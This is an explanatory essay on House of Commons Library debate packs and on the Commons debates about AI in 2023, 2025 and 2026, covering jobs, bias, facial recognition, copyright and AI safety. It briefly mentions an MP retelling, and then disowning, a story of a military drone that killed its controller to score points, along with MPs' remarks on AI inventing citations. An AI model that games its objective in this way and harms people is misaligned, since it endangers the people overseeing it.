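# House of Commons Library debate packs on artificial intelligence

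## What a debate pack is and how the Library makes one

The House of Commons Library is the research and information service of the elected chamber of the UK Parliament. Its researchers, statisticians and librarians serve MPs of every party, publishing free, politically impartial briefings and answering individual MPs' questions in confidence. A debate pack is one of the Library's shorter publications, a briefing for a single scheduled debate that is not about a bill. w4mp's *Research briefings, Insights, Debate Packs and more*, a guide for people who work for MPs, lists the usual contents as background information, parliamentary and press material, and suggested further reading. The Library's standard research briefings cover a bill or subject at greater length, and the Library updates them over time. Debate pack numbers begin with CDP, while research briefing numbers begin with CBP or,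 for older ones, SN.

By mid-2026 the Library's website listed about 2,400 packs, on subjects from shale gas to grassroots cricket clubs. They include packs on artificial intelligence in general (June 2023), AI and intellectual property (April 2025) and AI safety (December 2025). The Library prepares a pack once a debate is in the parliamentary timetable and does not choose the subjects of debates, so the rules for getting a debate largely determine which packs it can produce.

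### How a subject gets its debate

Most debates that have packs take place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. It hosted 14 of the 15 debates on one page of the House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* list for December 2025. According to UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates*, an MP moves that the House "has considered" a subject and a minister replies, with no amendments or votes. Tuesdays and Wednesdays each have two slots of 90 minutes, one of an hour and two of half an hour. MPs apply for these slots, and the Speaker's Office runs a ballot.

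An application to the ballot needs only one name. Bob Blackman, who chaired the Backbench Business Committee from 2024 to 2026, called this an anomaly because his committee asks for much more. His evidence appears in the Modernisation Committee's *Backbench Business Committee and Petitions* (2026). UK Parliament's *Order ID:292*, the standing order that set up the Backbench Business Committee in June 2010, lets it choose the business for the time that belongs to MPs who are not ministers. That time includes days in the Chamber, the first Tuesday slot in Westminster Hall, and a share of Thursday afternoons there.

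According to UK Parliament's *How to apply for a Backbench Business Committee debate*, an MP who wants one of these debates submits a form with a brief, neutral title, the type and length of debate, the reason for holding it, and a list of MPs who will speak. The form must arrive by 2.30pm on a Friday, and the applicant then argues for the debate in person at a public sitting on the Tuesday. Blackman said that the committee expects 15 supporters for a debate in the Chamber, drawn evenly from government and opposition parties, and eight for one in Westminster Hall. He added that the number of speakers usually matches the number of signatures, though the names may differ. About five applications come in each week. By May 2026 the queue for the Chamber was long enough to fill every Thursday until the November recess, and an MP might wait six months and then get ten days' notice.

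The public can also prompt debates through petitions. UK Parliament's *Petition debates* notes that MPs debate most petitions with more than 100,000 signatures. These debates take place on Mondays, and a member of the Petitions Committee usually opens them. The committee may pick smaller petitions, but its chair, Jamie Stone, told the same hearing as Blackman that it had lacked the time to do so. Sir David Natzler, a former Clerk of the House, had doubts about counting signatures at all. In the Modernisation Committee's *Backbench Business Committee and Petitions Committee Debates* (2026), he recalled a petition debate on grouse shooting, prompted by a television presenter, in which nobody spoke for the other side.

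The House of Commons Library also produces packs for debates that backbenchers did not start. Its *Debate Pack* list for June and July 2015 includes several for Opposition days, when the opposition parties choose the subject, and one for an emergency debate.

How strongly a pack indicates MPs' interest in a subject therefore depends on the kind of debate. A ballot debate may reflect only one interested MP and some luck. A committee debate in Westminster Hall needs eight MPs from both sides of the House, and a petition debate needs a large public campaign, whatever MPs think of it. Blackman's committee also favours debates timed to anniversaries and awareness weeks, and it avoids scheduling four health debates on one Thursday because a minister has to answer each. The absence of a pack is even weaker evidence, since an interested MP may still be in the queue or may have lost the ballot.

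### How the Library puts a pack together

Work on a pack begins when Parliament announces its forthcoming business. According to a standard description printed in the Library's 2015 packs, staff quickly prepared a briefing for "most, but not all" debates that were not about bills, in the Chamber or Westminster Hall, except those lasting only half an hour. The House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* list for December 2016 has nearly the same text, without the word "quickly". Four of the ten Westminster Hall slots on Tuesdays and Wednesdays last half an hour, as does the adjournment debate that ends the day in the Chamber. Under this rule, if an MP raised algorithmic hiring or deepfakes in one of these debates, the Library would not produce a pack for it.

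The House of Commons Library's current commitment is more selective. Under its *Editorial policy*, the Library aims to produce shorter briefings on "the most important non-legislative debates", but the policy doesn't explain how importance is judged. When deciding what to produce beyond these and its briefings on bills, the Library considers staff time, parliamentary business, MPs' questions, topical issues and new data.

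*Fire safety measures in schools* (Sutherland, Danby and Roberts, 2015) is an early debate pack of about a dozen pages, prepared for a Westminster Hall debate on 22 October 2015 and dated two days earlier. Its summary gives the time and place of the debate and the MP in charge, Sir David Amess. The pack then reprints the government's guidance on fire safety in school buildings, which is the position a minister would have to defend. The Library itself wrote one page of background on the programmes that pay for school buildings.

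The pack then reprints a whole article from *The Argus*, a local newspaper, about an arson attack on an Eastbourne primary school the week before. The article also covers a disagreement about sprinklers, which a teachers' union wanted in more schools and the council leader called expensive and hard to fit in older buildings.

The parliamentary questions go back to 2006 and are the most useful part for an MP who wants to press a minister. In 2008 a minister expected all new schools to have sprinklers, though they were not compulsory. By 2014 the policy was to install them in new buildings where a risk assessment had found "a real and significant risk". Sutherland and colleagues list the answers in order without pointing out the change. They also include an exchange from March 2015, seven months before Amess got his debate, in which he asked for one on this subject and was told there was unlikely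 to be time before the election.

The pack ends with five links. Two go to the National Union of Teachers, which was campaigning for sprinklers, and none go to an organisation that opposed them. The ministers' answers in the pack include the case against a general requirement, so the choice of links hardly proves bias. But the Library wrote little of the pack itself, so its judgement enters through what it chooses to reprint and link to.

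This pack has no section for select committee reports or earlier debates, which other packs include where they exist. A committee report gives an MP evidence from witnesses and recommendations to which the government replies. The record of an earlier debate in Hansard, the official report, shows what ministers have already said or promised.

Under the current policy, authors and the Library's Director of Research decide what to include or omit, and when to update. The policy gives no role in these decisions to the MP who opens the debate or the department that responds to it. On controversial subjects, authors often include a range of views, which the policy distinguishes from the Library's own. An accompanying statement on AI says that staff sometimes use AI tools to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility, but that human staff write and peer review every publication and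 are responsible for all of it.

These are real safeguards, but the Library has to apply them quickly. Excluding one anomalous entry on the December 2025 page, the other 14 packs are dated one to seven days before their debates. Six of them, including the AI safety pack, are dated the day before, so an MP with a morning debate could have had the final version for less than 24 hours. The fire safety pack also shows signs of haste, as its back page still has the template placeholder "<Report number>" instead of a number.

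An MP may have read more than the pack. Sutherland and colleagues told MPs that the Library could prepare more detailed briefing on request, and that service is confidential. Speeches can therefore draw on unpublished Library material, as well as whatever charities, companies and party staff send in. A phrase that appears in both a pack and a speech is at most weak evidence that the MP took it from the pack.

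### Size and dates

In June 2026 the online list had 162 pages of about 15 packs each. The second-to-last page covers 15 June to 9 July 2015, so the online series begins around then and has averaged about 220 packs a year.

The list's dates don't always show when a pack first appeared. The Library's publication date is the date of the last significant amendment, so revising a pack after the debate moves it up the list. This is the most likely explanation for why a pack on government support for independent lifeboats is dated 12 December 2025, when its description announces a debate on 29 October, more than six weeks earlier. Other packs could also have first appeared earlier than their dates suggest. The short gaps above are therefore the time between the final version and the debate, and an MP may have seen an earlier version.

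The descriptions also contain mistakes. One entry from early 2026 gives two dates together, "Tuesday 3 February 27 January". Another dates a debate on secondary breast cancer to "Thursday 11 May 2026", but that day was a Monday. The entry is at the top of the list, which suggests the debate was in June. Hansard is more reliable for debate dates.

### Research on the Library's sources and impartiality

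Little independent research covers how the Library's staff work, and none of it looks at debate packs separately. The fullest study is *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (Maisuria, 2025), by an education professor at the University of the West of England who held a fellowship in Parliament. Maisuria surveyed staff of the Research and Information unit, which includes the Library and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. In 2024, 47 of them completed an anonymous online questionnaire and 19 gave interviews averaging 35 minutes.

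Staff were willing to use academic research but faced four obstacles. Many journals are behind paywalls, and buying a single article takes longer than the work allows. Researchers who had not studied a field often did not know its journals or leading authors, so they used ordinary search engines, which can miss academic papers. Peer review can take months, by which time Parliament may have moved on. Think tanks and similar bodies time their publications to parliamentary business and write in a style that is easier to use. Staff also had to be impartial but did not know the political allegiances of individual academics, so some avoided academic work and others paired it with an opposing view. Maisuria warns that pairing can create a false balance, in which a minority position gets the same weight as an established one.

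The participants were volunteers, the Library hosted the project, and Maisuria asked people about their habits without counting the sources in their briefings. Still, the finding about time probably applies especially to packs. If staff across the unit find journal articles too slow to obtain, an author with a debate two days away will have even less time to get them. Packs therefore probably rely on government pages, newspapers and campaign groups, as the one on fire safety does. That would be a considerable limit for packs on AI, because much of the technical evidence is in research papers.

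Sun (2025), in *Measuring the impartiality of UK parliamentary research services using automatic annotation*, proposes a way to measure how impartial the Library's briefings are. The project covers the Library's briefings on immigration from 1999 to 2024 and defines impartiality as presenting information without privileging a party or expressing personal opinions. Software labels the "semantic frames" in each text, which are the kinds of situation its words evoke. The researcher can then see how often competing frames of the same policy appear, how the text treats sources with different political leanings, and where it openly expresses a judgement. The 2025 conference poster covers the first stage, which checks the software's labels against labels that people assigned by hand. Its abstract includes no finding on whether the Library's briefings are impartial.

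The method would need some adapting for debate packs, because many of the words in a pack come from ministers, journalists and other MPs, while a research briefing is mostly in the author's own words. A count of frames in a pack would partly measure how those other people framed the subject. A fair test would also have to account for what the author could have included but left out.

### The change of 2026

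The list of debate packs thinned abruptly in the spring of 2026. One page of the House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* list holds 15 packs dated from 29 January to 23 February, less than four weeks. The next 15, on the page that opens with *Secondary breast cancer*, cover more than three months. At least seven of these were for debates between 3 and 9 March, and only a handful belong to the rest of the period up to June.

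MPs were still holding debates in March 2026. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin 16 March 2026* (2026) links to a Library briefing for a petition debate on by-elections when MPs change party, and its *Parliament Matters Bulletin 23 March 2026* (2026) links to one for a petition debate on a clinical trial of puberty blockers. Neither subject appears among the debate packs. However, either link could lead to an older research briefing on the same subject, and the end of the parliamentary session that spring reduced the number of sitting days, so the short list of debate packs is not conclusive on its own.

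The numbering later in the year is stronger evidence. None of the more than 200 entries from 20 October to 4 December in UK Parliament's *House of Commons*, a feed of the Library's new publications, has a CDP number. The feed lists "A debate on hunting trophy imports" (4 November) as CBP-12271, "Debate on digital exclusion" (25 November) as CBP-12315, and "Debate on the impact of energy policy on the UK economy" (3 December) as CBP-12339. Briefings for petition debates also have CBP numbers.

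The Library seems to have begun moving its debate briefings into the main research series in about the second week of March 2026, with a few packs still coming out under the old label until June. This is an inference, because the Library does not appear to have announced a change. The editorial policy is consistent with it, since it mentions "shorter briefings" for debates and never uses the term "debate pack". Debate briefings are now harder to recognise. Some titles still start with "Debate on", but others, such as "Glyphosate" or "Chalk streams", don't show whether a debate prompted them. A count of CDP numbers would make it look as if interest in almost any subject, including AI, had collapsed after March 2026, when only the label had changed.

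## The first general debate on AI, June 2023

On Thursday 29 June 2023 the Commons debated a motion that it "has considered artificial intelligence". Matt Warman, a Conservative backbencher who had covered part of the AI brief as a minister, opened the debate in time allocated by the Backbench Business Committee. The Library's pack, *Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 28 June and listed under "Press and media", "Sciences" and "Technology". The listing includes when and where the debate would happen and who would open it, but it doesn't itemise the pack's contents, so we can't use it to compare the pack with what MPs said.

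A House of Lords Library briefing for a Lords debate on 24 July 2023 quoted definitions of AI that the Commons Library had recently drawn from Stanford University research and other sources. Under these definitions, narrow AI performs a specific task, such as recognising speech, and cannot adapt to another, while "general" AI would have the capacity to learn and reason. The definitions may come from the June pack, an April pack on AI and jobs, or a research briefing.

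Robin Millar, a Conservative, made a similar distinction in the June debate. He said that a self-driving car that had learned only about erratic drivers would be unable to respond to a falling tree, whereas a teenage driver would see the danger at once. But the distinction is common in writing about AI, and Millar said only that he was echoing things he had read.

### Why Warman wanted a debate

Warman found it "extraordinary" that the House had never held a general debate on AI, according to the Hansard text in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wanted MPs to have a chance to respond to a technology that had advanced even since the government's March 2023 white paper. He also wanted them to discuss how the state could regulate AI in the public interest while using it to improve public services.

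Only seven MPs (four Conservatives, two Labour and one from the Scottish National Party) spoke before the front benches' closing speeches. That is about half the 15 supporters that the Backbench Business Committee now expects for a debate in the Chamber. Several of the seven were already working on the subject. Darren Jones chaired the Business and Trade Committee. Greg Clark chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was investigating how to govern AI, and Dawn Butler was a member of it. The debate is therefore better evidence of what a few specialists thought than of interest across the House.

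### Jobs, data and discrimination

Warman thought existing law dealt with most of the problems. For example, an employer may not discriminate, whether or not software helps to choose staff. He saw Parliament's task as finding the gaps, as it had when it made upskirting an offence because the law on voyeurism did not cover it. His best example of a gap was a warehouse that records its workers' temperature and movements, supposedly for their welfare, and could infer from the data that a woman is pregnant. The law prohibits discriminating against her but allows the warehouse to collect the data. Warman didn't want to ban the collection and favoured a "middle ground", which he did not define.

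He expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, after a difficult period that he called a "hump". He wanted the government to work out which regions would suffer most, such as those with many call centres, and to concentrate training there. Jones also expected new jobs, but he doubted that the welfare system could support people through the change. He said that AI would affect journalists, lawyers and managers as well as low-paid workers, and that universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age, would go "nowhere near" covering their mortgages or rents. He saw the government's role as more about public services and the welfare state than about regulation. Neither man offered evidence of how long the hump might last, which would greatly affect whether retraining was enough.

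Clark gave the fullest list of problems, drawing on evidence to his committee. A bank that sees a customer pay a firm of divorce solicitors can predict money trouble about six months ahead, and he asked whether it should be allowed to lower the customer's credit rating. Small developers need data and computing power that large companies control. The operator of a system may not know why it made a recommendation, which he called a profound challenge to a scientific method that depends on openness. He also asked whether developers should have to find out what their customers intend to do with AI, as banks must when they guard against money laundering. Clark hoped to publish an interim report before the autumn, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) came out on 31 August.

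Butler, a former computer programmer, spoke mainly about discrimination. She said automated passport checks had told people with disabilities that their eyes were closed. She also warned that medical AI would inherit the flaws of body mass index, a measure that an astronomer and mathematician devised in the 1800s to describe the average man. Millar thought a system was biased only if someone had deliberately programmed it to be. Butler correctly replied that the bias comes from the data. If a company has mostly hired men, software trained on its records can favour men without anyone writing such a rule.

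MPs' knowledge of the technology varied in other ways too. Jo Gideon, a Conservative, said that AI was thankfully not given to making things up. About an hour earlier, Warman had told the House about lawyers whose AI-assisted cases cited fictional references.

The sharpest disagreement over evidence was about facial recognition. Clark cited a National Physical Laboratory study, commissioned by the Metropolitan Police, that found no evidence of racial bias in the force's system. He added that the laboratory had compared the system's outputs but had not examined its proprietary algorithm. Butler replied that the force's own report did show bias, particularly against black and Asian women, and that the results were "86% incorrect". She did not explain what the percentage measured, so it can't be compared with the laboratory's finding. Clark accepted that his committee would have to look at the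 question closely.

Butler wanted the police to delete their images of innocent people, which she said numbered in the millions, and called for a "digital Bill of Rights" to outlaw the most dangerous uses of AI. She also opposed a data protection bill then before Parliament because it would change the definition of personal data and, in her view, leave people with little recourse when companies misused their data. The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election.

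MPs spent much less time on extreme risk, although the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just announced a global summit on AI safety for that autumn. Warman retold a story about a military drone that killed its human controller to score more points, then revealed that no such experiment had taken place. Clark called much of the talk of catastrophe speculative and asked for "cool, analytical heads". Millar argued that a malevolent general intelligence could not appear suddenly, because a tenfold increase in processing would need a similar increase in hardware, at enormous expense. His argument concerns only speed and does not address what companies might build if they were willing to pay. Gideon came closest to the opposite view when she warned that it would be too late for safeguards once AI was "beyond our control".

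### The white paper and the minister's reply

The white paper left AI to existing regulators, each of which would apply a set of high-level principles in its own sector, with some central support from government. Clark thought this a sensible start. The medicines regulator, for example, has long experience of supervising clinical trials, so it is well placed to judge AI in drug discovery. Butler wanted new, legally binding rules. Gideon generally supported light regulation but described how the Dutch tax authorities had used an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. The tool wrongly identified families as fraudsters. Some faced financial ruin, and officials told those who appealed that they could not see the algorithm's inputs.

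Gideon and Alex Davies-Jones, who replied for Labour, criticised the white paper in almost the same words. Both said that it placed no "new obligations on public bodies to be transparent about their use of AI". Both then discussed standards of accuracy and non-discrimination, ways of challenging wrong decisions, and the government's "test and learn" approach. It seems likelier that both had received the same briefing than that Davies-Jones took these points from Gideon's speech, about 40 minutes earlier. The critical slant suggests that any such briefing came from a campaign group rather than the Library, which has to be impartial.

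Davies-Jones also said the white paper had become out of date within months of its publication, and complained that its consultations and road maps would take up to two years. She asked the minister whether he had assessed the case for regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers use to build other products.

Paul Scully, the junior minister for science, innovation and technology, answered that the white paper's flexibility kept it up to date. The government had consulted more than 130 organisations, and he said that developers, business users and funders had praised the approach. Most of the complaints in the debate, however, concerned people whom AI might harm. He pointed to £2.5 billion of investment since 2014 and to agreements with the United States and Japan. He offered no assessment of foundation models, but said that the summit would consider "frontier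 systems".

The minister who replied said nothing about police facial recognition or about benefits for people who lose their jobs. This is partly because one minister replies for the whole government, and policing and benefits belong to other departments.

The white paper remained Conservative policy until the party lost the July 2024 general election. In the King's Speech that month, the new Labour government said it would seek to pass laws governing developers of the most powerful models, which was close to what Davies-Jones had asked Scully to consider. The government continued to leave most uses of AI to existing regulators.

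### Two earlier debates that spring

MPs had already debated parts of the subject that spring. On 26 April Mick Whitley, a Labour backbencher, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI and the labour market. The House of Commons Library lists a pack for it, dated the day before, under the single label "Work and incomes". The Hansard text in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023) lists a relevant select committee report on the UK labour market after the pandemic, so MPs had an official reference to evidence on jobs even if they did not open the pack.

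Labour's complaint in that debate was narrower than Davies-Jones's would be in June. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market Debate* (2023), the party's speaker said that government publications, including the white paper, had not kept up with how technology was changing the way employers organise and supervise work. *Westminster Hall debate on the impact of AI at work*, a note by the Institute for the Future of Work, records that Justin Madders, the shadow minister for employment rights, cited the institute's research on how rarely employers consult workers before introducing such technology. Kevin Hollinrake of the Department for Business and Trade replied for the government, whereas a different department answered in June.

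Jones's debate on 22 May was the adjournment debate that ended the day's business in the Chamber. It covered the government's 2021 national AI strategy and the AI ethics framework of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Jones began at about 9.10pm, according to the text in Streetguide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), and argued that Britain was at a turning point after leaving the European Union. In June he summed up this speech as a choice between a country where workers shared the gains through better pay and more time off, and one where companies kept the profits while workers lost hours or jobs.

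That debate seems to have had no pack. None of the packs the House of Commons Library lists from 9 to 31 May is on AI, which fits its practice of not producing them for half-hour debates. Two of the three AI debates that spring therefore had packs. An MP with a long-standing interest in AI secured the third debate.

### Other packs before 2025

The Library's labels make its AI packs hard to count. A search only under "Technology" would find the June 2023 pack but miss the one on jobs. It would also find packs that may have little to do with AI. One, dated 29 August 2024, was for a Chamber debate on technology in public services. Another was for a debate that John Penrose opened on 16 January 2024 on misinformation and disinformation in "online filter bubbles", where people mostly see material that matches their existing views. The Library's publications list, *Science, environment and technology*,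 does not mention AI in its description of the filter bubbles pack.

The filter bubbles pack, written for a debate in January 2024, was later cited in evidence to a select committee. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) cites it for the usual distinction between disinformation and misinformation, the second of which people spread inadvertently. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns on privacy and free speech, then argues that both terms are too subjective.

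The pack on police use of live facial recognition is the clearest case of an AI pack filed under another heading. The House of Commons Library labels it "Institutions", "Police" and "Security". Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as cameras film them. The pack is dated 11 November 2024, two days before Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, opened the debate in Westminster Hall.

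Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition* reported an emerging consensus among MPs that the technology needed its own law. Whittingdale later told PoliticsHome that it was "pretty extraordinary" that his had been the only debate. That is true, at most, of debates specifically on live facial recognition. Jones had opened a Westminster Hall debate on facial recognition and the government's biometrics strategy on 1 May 2019 (the text is in Streetguide's *Facial Recognition and the Biometrics Strategy*, 2019), and Butler had raised the police's use of live facial recognition in June 2023.

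A year after Whittingdale's debate there was still no dedicated law, and PoliticsHome described guidance from the College of Policing as the most direct instructions for forces. The dispute over bias also continued. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology*, a letter to the Home Secretary dated 19 March 2026, followed up concerns the committee's chair had raised the previous December about racial and gender bias and the technology's use on children.

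## AI and intellectual property, April 2025

On Wednesday 23 April 2025, James Frith, a Labour backbencher, opened a Westminster Hall debate on the impact of AI on intellectual property. Most of it concerned whether companies may train AI models on books, songs and pictures without the copyright owners' permission. The House of Commons Library's pack, *Impact of AI on intellectual property*, is dated 22 April and filed under "Business", "Culture, media and sport", "Press and media" and "Technology". The listing otherwise gives only the debate's time and place and Frith's name, so it does not show how the pack balanced creators against technology firms.

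Much recent material was available for the pack. The government's consultation on copyright and AI ended in February, and the Commons culture and science committees questioned witnesses together that month. The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025) records that Frith took part as a member of the culture committee. Start-ups wanted a broad exception to copyright, and Google and OpenAI did not attend. The House of Lords Library's *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025) came out on 27 January, three days before peers debated the government's plan.

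Written questions would have been less useful. Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2025) records that on 18 February Chris Bryant, the minister who later replied to Frith, accepted that AI might reduce creators' income by substituting for their work. But an MP who asked on 7 April about transparency and compensation for past use got no answer until 28 April, five days after the debate.

The House of Commons Library's *Technology* list has no other debate pack on AI and the creative industries between September 2024 and March 2026, though the Library could have listed one only under culture. The closest item is a January 2026 research briefing on labelling AI-generated content.

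### Permission, payment and the opt-out

In the UK, copying protected material infringes copyright unless the owner has licensed it or an exception applies. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, restated this rule in the answer of 28 April, available on Parallel Parliament. One exception allows text and data mining, which uses software to look for patterns in large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. Commercial developers want more freedom because their largest models are trained on billions of items, many of them copyright works.

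The government's consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the consultation's four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception that owners could opt out of, with rules on transparency. The government preferred the last option, under which a developer could use a novelist's books without her permission unless she had formally reserved her rights.

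Creators objected that models would be trained on their work without payment and would then compete with them. They also thought the opt-out impractical. Website owners usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, in which they ask automated programs not to access the site. Bryant told MPs that this method did not suit people who posted their work online to advertise it, because they did not want to disappear from the internet. Frith cited a report by TollBit, a company that tracks such programs, showing that many of them ignored the file.

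Frith also argued that an opt-out was a formality, and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let countries make authors complete formalities before they can enjoy their rights. The EU adopted a similar opt-out in 2019, however, so its lawmakers evidently thought the treaty allowed one.

Technology firms argued that a copyright exception would help AI development in Britain. Some thought that even the opt-out was too strict, because other countries offered developers more freedom. Developers often train models where copyright law is most flexible, so a strict British law might only send the work abroad. But a looser law might not bring much of it back. The government conceded in 2026 that it did not know how much investment reform would attract, which weakens the economic case for the exception it had preferred.

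The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the opt-out. Many of them had used or adapted template letters from campaigning organisations, so the total is better evidence of how well the creative industries had organised than of public opinion.

### What MPs asked for

Frith said that copyright law was already clear and the problem was that owners could not see which works a company had used. According to Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025), he wanted developers to disclose the copyright works they used to train or fine-tune their models. He asked the government to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then before Parliament, to give itself power to regulate transparency, consent, copyright and compensation. He also wanted stronger "personality rights" to protect a performer's voice and likeness, as the actors' union Equity had proposed.

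Someone from a large technology company had told Frith that training a model was like using a library. Frith replied that libraries pay for their books. That is a good answer to a company that used pirated copies, but Frith would still have wanted a developer that bought one copy of every book to take out a licence. His other reply, that machines learn on a far larger scale than people, deals better with that case.

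In April 2025, Carolyn Harris, a Labour MP, said that Meta had used 7.5 million pirated books from the LibGen database to train its Llama 3 model. A Society of Authors petition calling for action had 50,000 signatures. The database included work by the crime novelist Marion Todd, a constituent of another MP.

Emily Darlington, also Labour, cited a survey in which 84% of visual artists said they would license their work for fair payment. She said social media platforms strip out the attached data that could identify an image's owner. Another speaker pointed out that the *Financial Times* had already licensed its journalism to OpenAI, and wanted small, independent creators to be able to make such deals.

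Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, called the opt-out "utterly unworkable". She denied that artists opposed AI, citing a 2023 Deloitte survey in which 74% of digital artists already used it. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party said the plan had upset everyone from Thom Yorke to Rupert Murdoch. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative front bench welcomed what it understood to be a second look at the preferred option. The Liberal Democrats Max Wilkinson and Vikki Slade also spoke, as did Labour's Samantha Niblett and Jonathan Davies.

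Backbenchers offered little argument for the exception. Complete Music Update's *Chris Bryant tells MPs he’s “determined” to make AI and copyright compromise* (2025), a music trade press report, mentions none who defended it. Frith had asked for evidence before the debate, and representatives of the creative industries came to watch. Frith, Dinenage and Darlington had all sat in the joint committee session in February, so this was again partly a debate among specialists. But Frith also cited a YouGov survey in which 92% of MPs thought AI companies should declare their training data. The survey is better evidence of wide support than attendance at a debate, although an MP can agree with a pollster's question without raising the subject in Parliament.

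### The minister's answer

Bryant, the minister for creative industries, agreed with much of this. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that using pirated books was "patently wrong" and that newspapers had reported that Meta had taken his own work too. He accepted that the civil courts worked best for people with lawyers and money. He called transparency "vital but not simple", because a list of millions or billions of web addresses would not help anyone looking for their own work. He thought the EU, which had transparency rules, had yet to find a workable system.

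He also agreed with Frith that no technical means of opting out yet worked. He was "determined to make it happen" and said that Britain would lead the world if it managed this in 12 to 18 months. His assurance to MPs depended on such a system, but he did not say who would build it or what would happen if nobody did.

Bryant added that the data bill contained no opt-out to remove. That was true, but MPs were worried about the consultation, where the opt-out was still the government's preferred option. Frith ended by promising to send Bryant his questions again.

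### What had changed since February 2023

The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney had opened a similar debate in Westminster Hall on 1 February 2023. The Library does not prepare packs for half-hour debates, but Streetguide's text shows that this one had about an hour, so that practice would not have ruled out a pack. It is unclear whether the Library made one. UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property rights for creative workers* shows that Olney had another source, a survey in which artists, musicians and performers described their experiences.

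The Conservative government of the time had proposed extending the text and data mining exception to cover any purpose, including commercial use. Olney questioned this and wanted creators to opt in before anyone used their work. George Freeman, the minister responsible, welcomed the chance to "put the record straight", according to his website, and the government backed away from the plan. Olney was not reassured, and that April she tabled an early day motion, a way for MPs to put an opinion on record, calling on ministers to scrap the plan. UK Parliament (2023) lists 12 signatures.

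The culture committee addressed the subject in a report of 30 August 2023, described in Harbottle & Lewis' *MPs’ report on AI and creative technology*. It recommended that the government drop plans for a broad exception and make clear that AI developers needed licences, according to DLA Piper's *Latest proposals from the UK Parliament to protect creative industries*. Sixteen months later, a Labour government again proposed an exception, this time with an opt-out. Frith and his colleagues were therefore opposing a revised version of a plan MPs had already resisted.

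MPs' questions had become more practical. Olney's motion was about the "potential" impact of AI, and she said that nobody had heard of ChatGPT when she applied for the debate. Frith's motion left out "potential". By the time of his debate, MPs could name authors whose books were in a training database and companies that had signed licences. They also spent more time on how artists could find out what a developer had used, because a right to refuse or to charge is of little use without that information.

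### The Act and the government's change of mind

The House of Lords tried to add a transparency requirement to the data bill. On 22 May 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked the Commons to reject it. In the same debate (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)), he said he regretted the timing of the consultation and having named a preferred option. The government offered reports instead. In another debate, also on Westminster Brief, Bryant told MPs that the government had shortened the deadline for these reports from 12 months to nine and promised that they would cover enforcement and models trained overseas.

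The Data (Use and Access) Act passed on 19 June 2025 without the power Frith had wanted. In *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, Wilkins (2026) explains that section 135 required an economic impact assessment and section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Ministers also had to update Parliament on their progress within six months, and did so on 15 December.

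Shortly before the report was due, a Lords committee urged the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and put licensing first. The committee wanted developers to disclose more than the general summaries that EU law requires, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. It no longer preferred the opt-out, and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident a reform would meet its aims for creators and the economy. It would leave licensing to the market and work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, with legislation only a possibility. It also proposed to end the copyright protection that Britain has given since 1988 to computer-generated works with no human author. It would consider a new right over digital copies of a person's voice or face, which is close to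 what Frith had asked for.

The April 2025 pack is therefore out of date on the government's preferred option, the data bill's progress and the analysis of responses, which was unfinished at the time. The basic law on copying has not changed, nor has most of the argument about who should pay.

The opt-out could still return. In its reply to the Lords committee, published on 15 May 2026, the government again had no preferred option but did not expressly rule out a broad exception, as Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* notes. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied on 27 August that it was looking at best practice. The petition had passed 10,000 signatures, a tenth of the number needed for MPs to consider a debate.

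In a letter of 13 October 2026, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, which department now led on AI and copyright after a government reorganisation. She also asked when he would launch a consultation on digital copies of people, which the government had planned for the summer, and when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online. Bryant's 18 months were almost over, and creators still did not have the opt-out technology he had hoped for.

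The courts may settle some of the law before ministers do. In 2025 Getty Images, a picture agency, failed to persuade the High Court that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright in Britain. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the appeal will leave some questions about AI and copyright unanswered, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

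## AI safety in December 2025 and the AI debates of 2026

On Wednesday 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety. The House of Commons Library dates its pack, *Debate on AI safety*, to the day before and files it only under "Technology". The entry gives the time and place of the debate and Mohamed's name, but not how the pack defined AI safety or whose evidence it used.

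MPs win the Wednesday afternoon slots by ballot, so Mohamed needed no supporters to get one. Even so, the text on Parallel Parliament has speeches from 13 backbenchers, including Mohamed, compared with seven in June 2023, although most of the 13 had only three minutes each. Seven were Labour MPs and three were independents. No Conservative backbencher made a speech, whereas Conservatives had made four of the seven in 2023. This is weak evidence that the party had lost interest, because it had far fewer MPs by the time of Mohamed's debate.

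### Mohamed's case for a law

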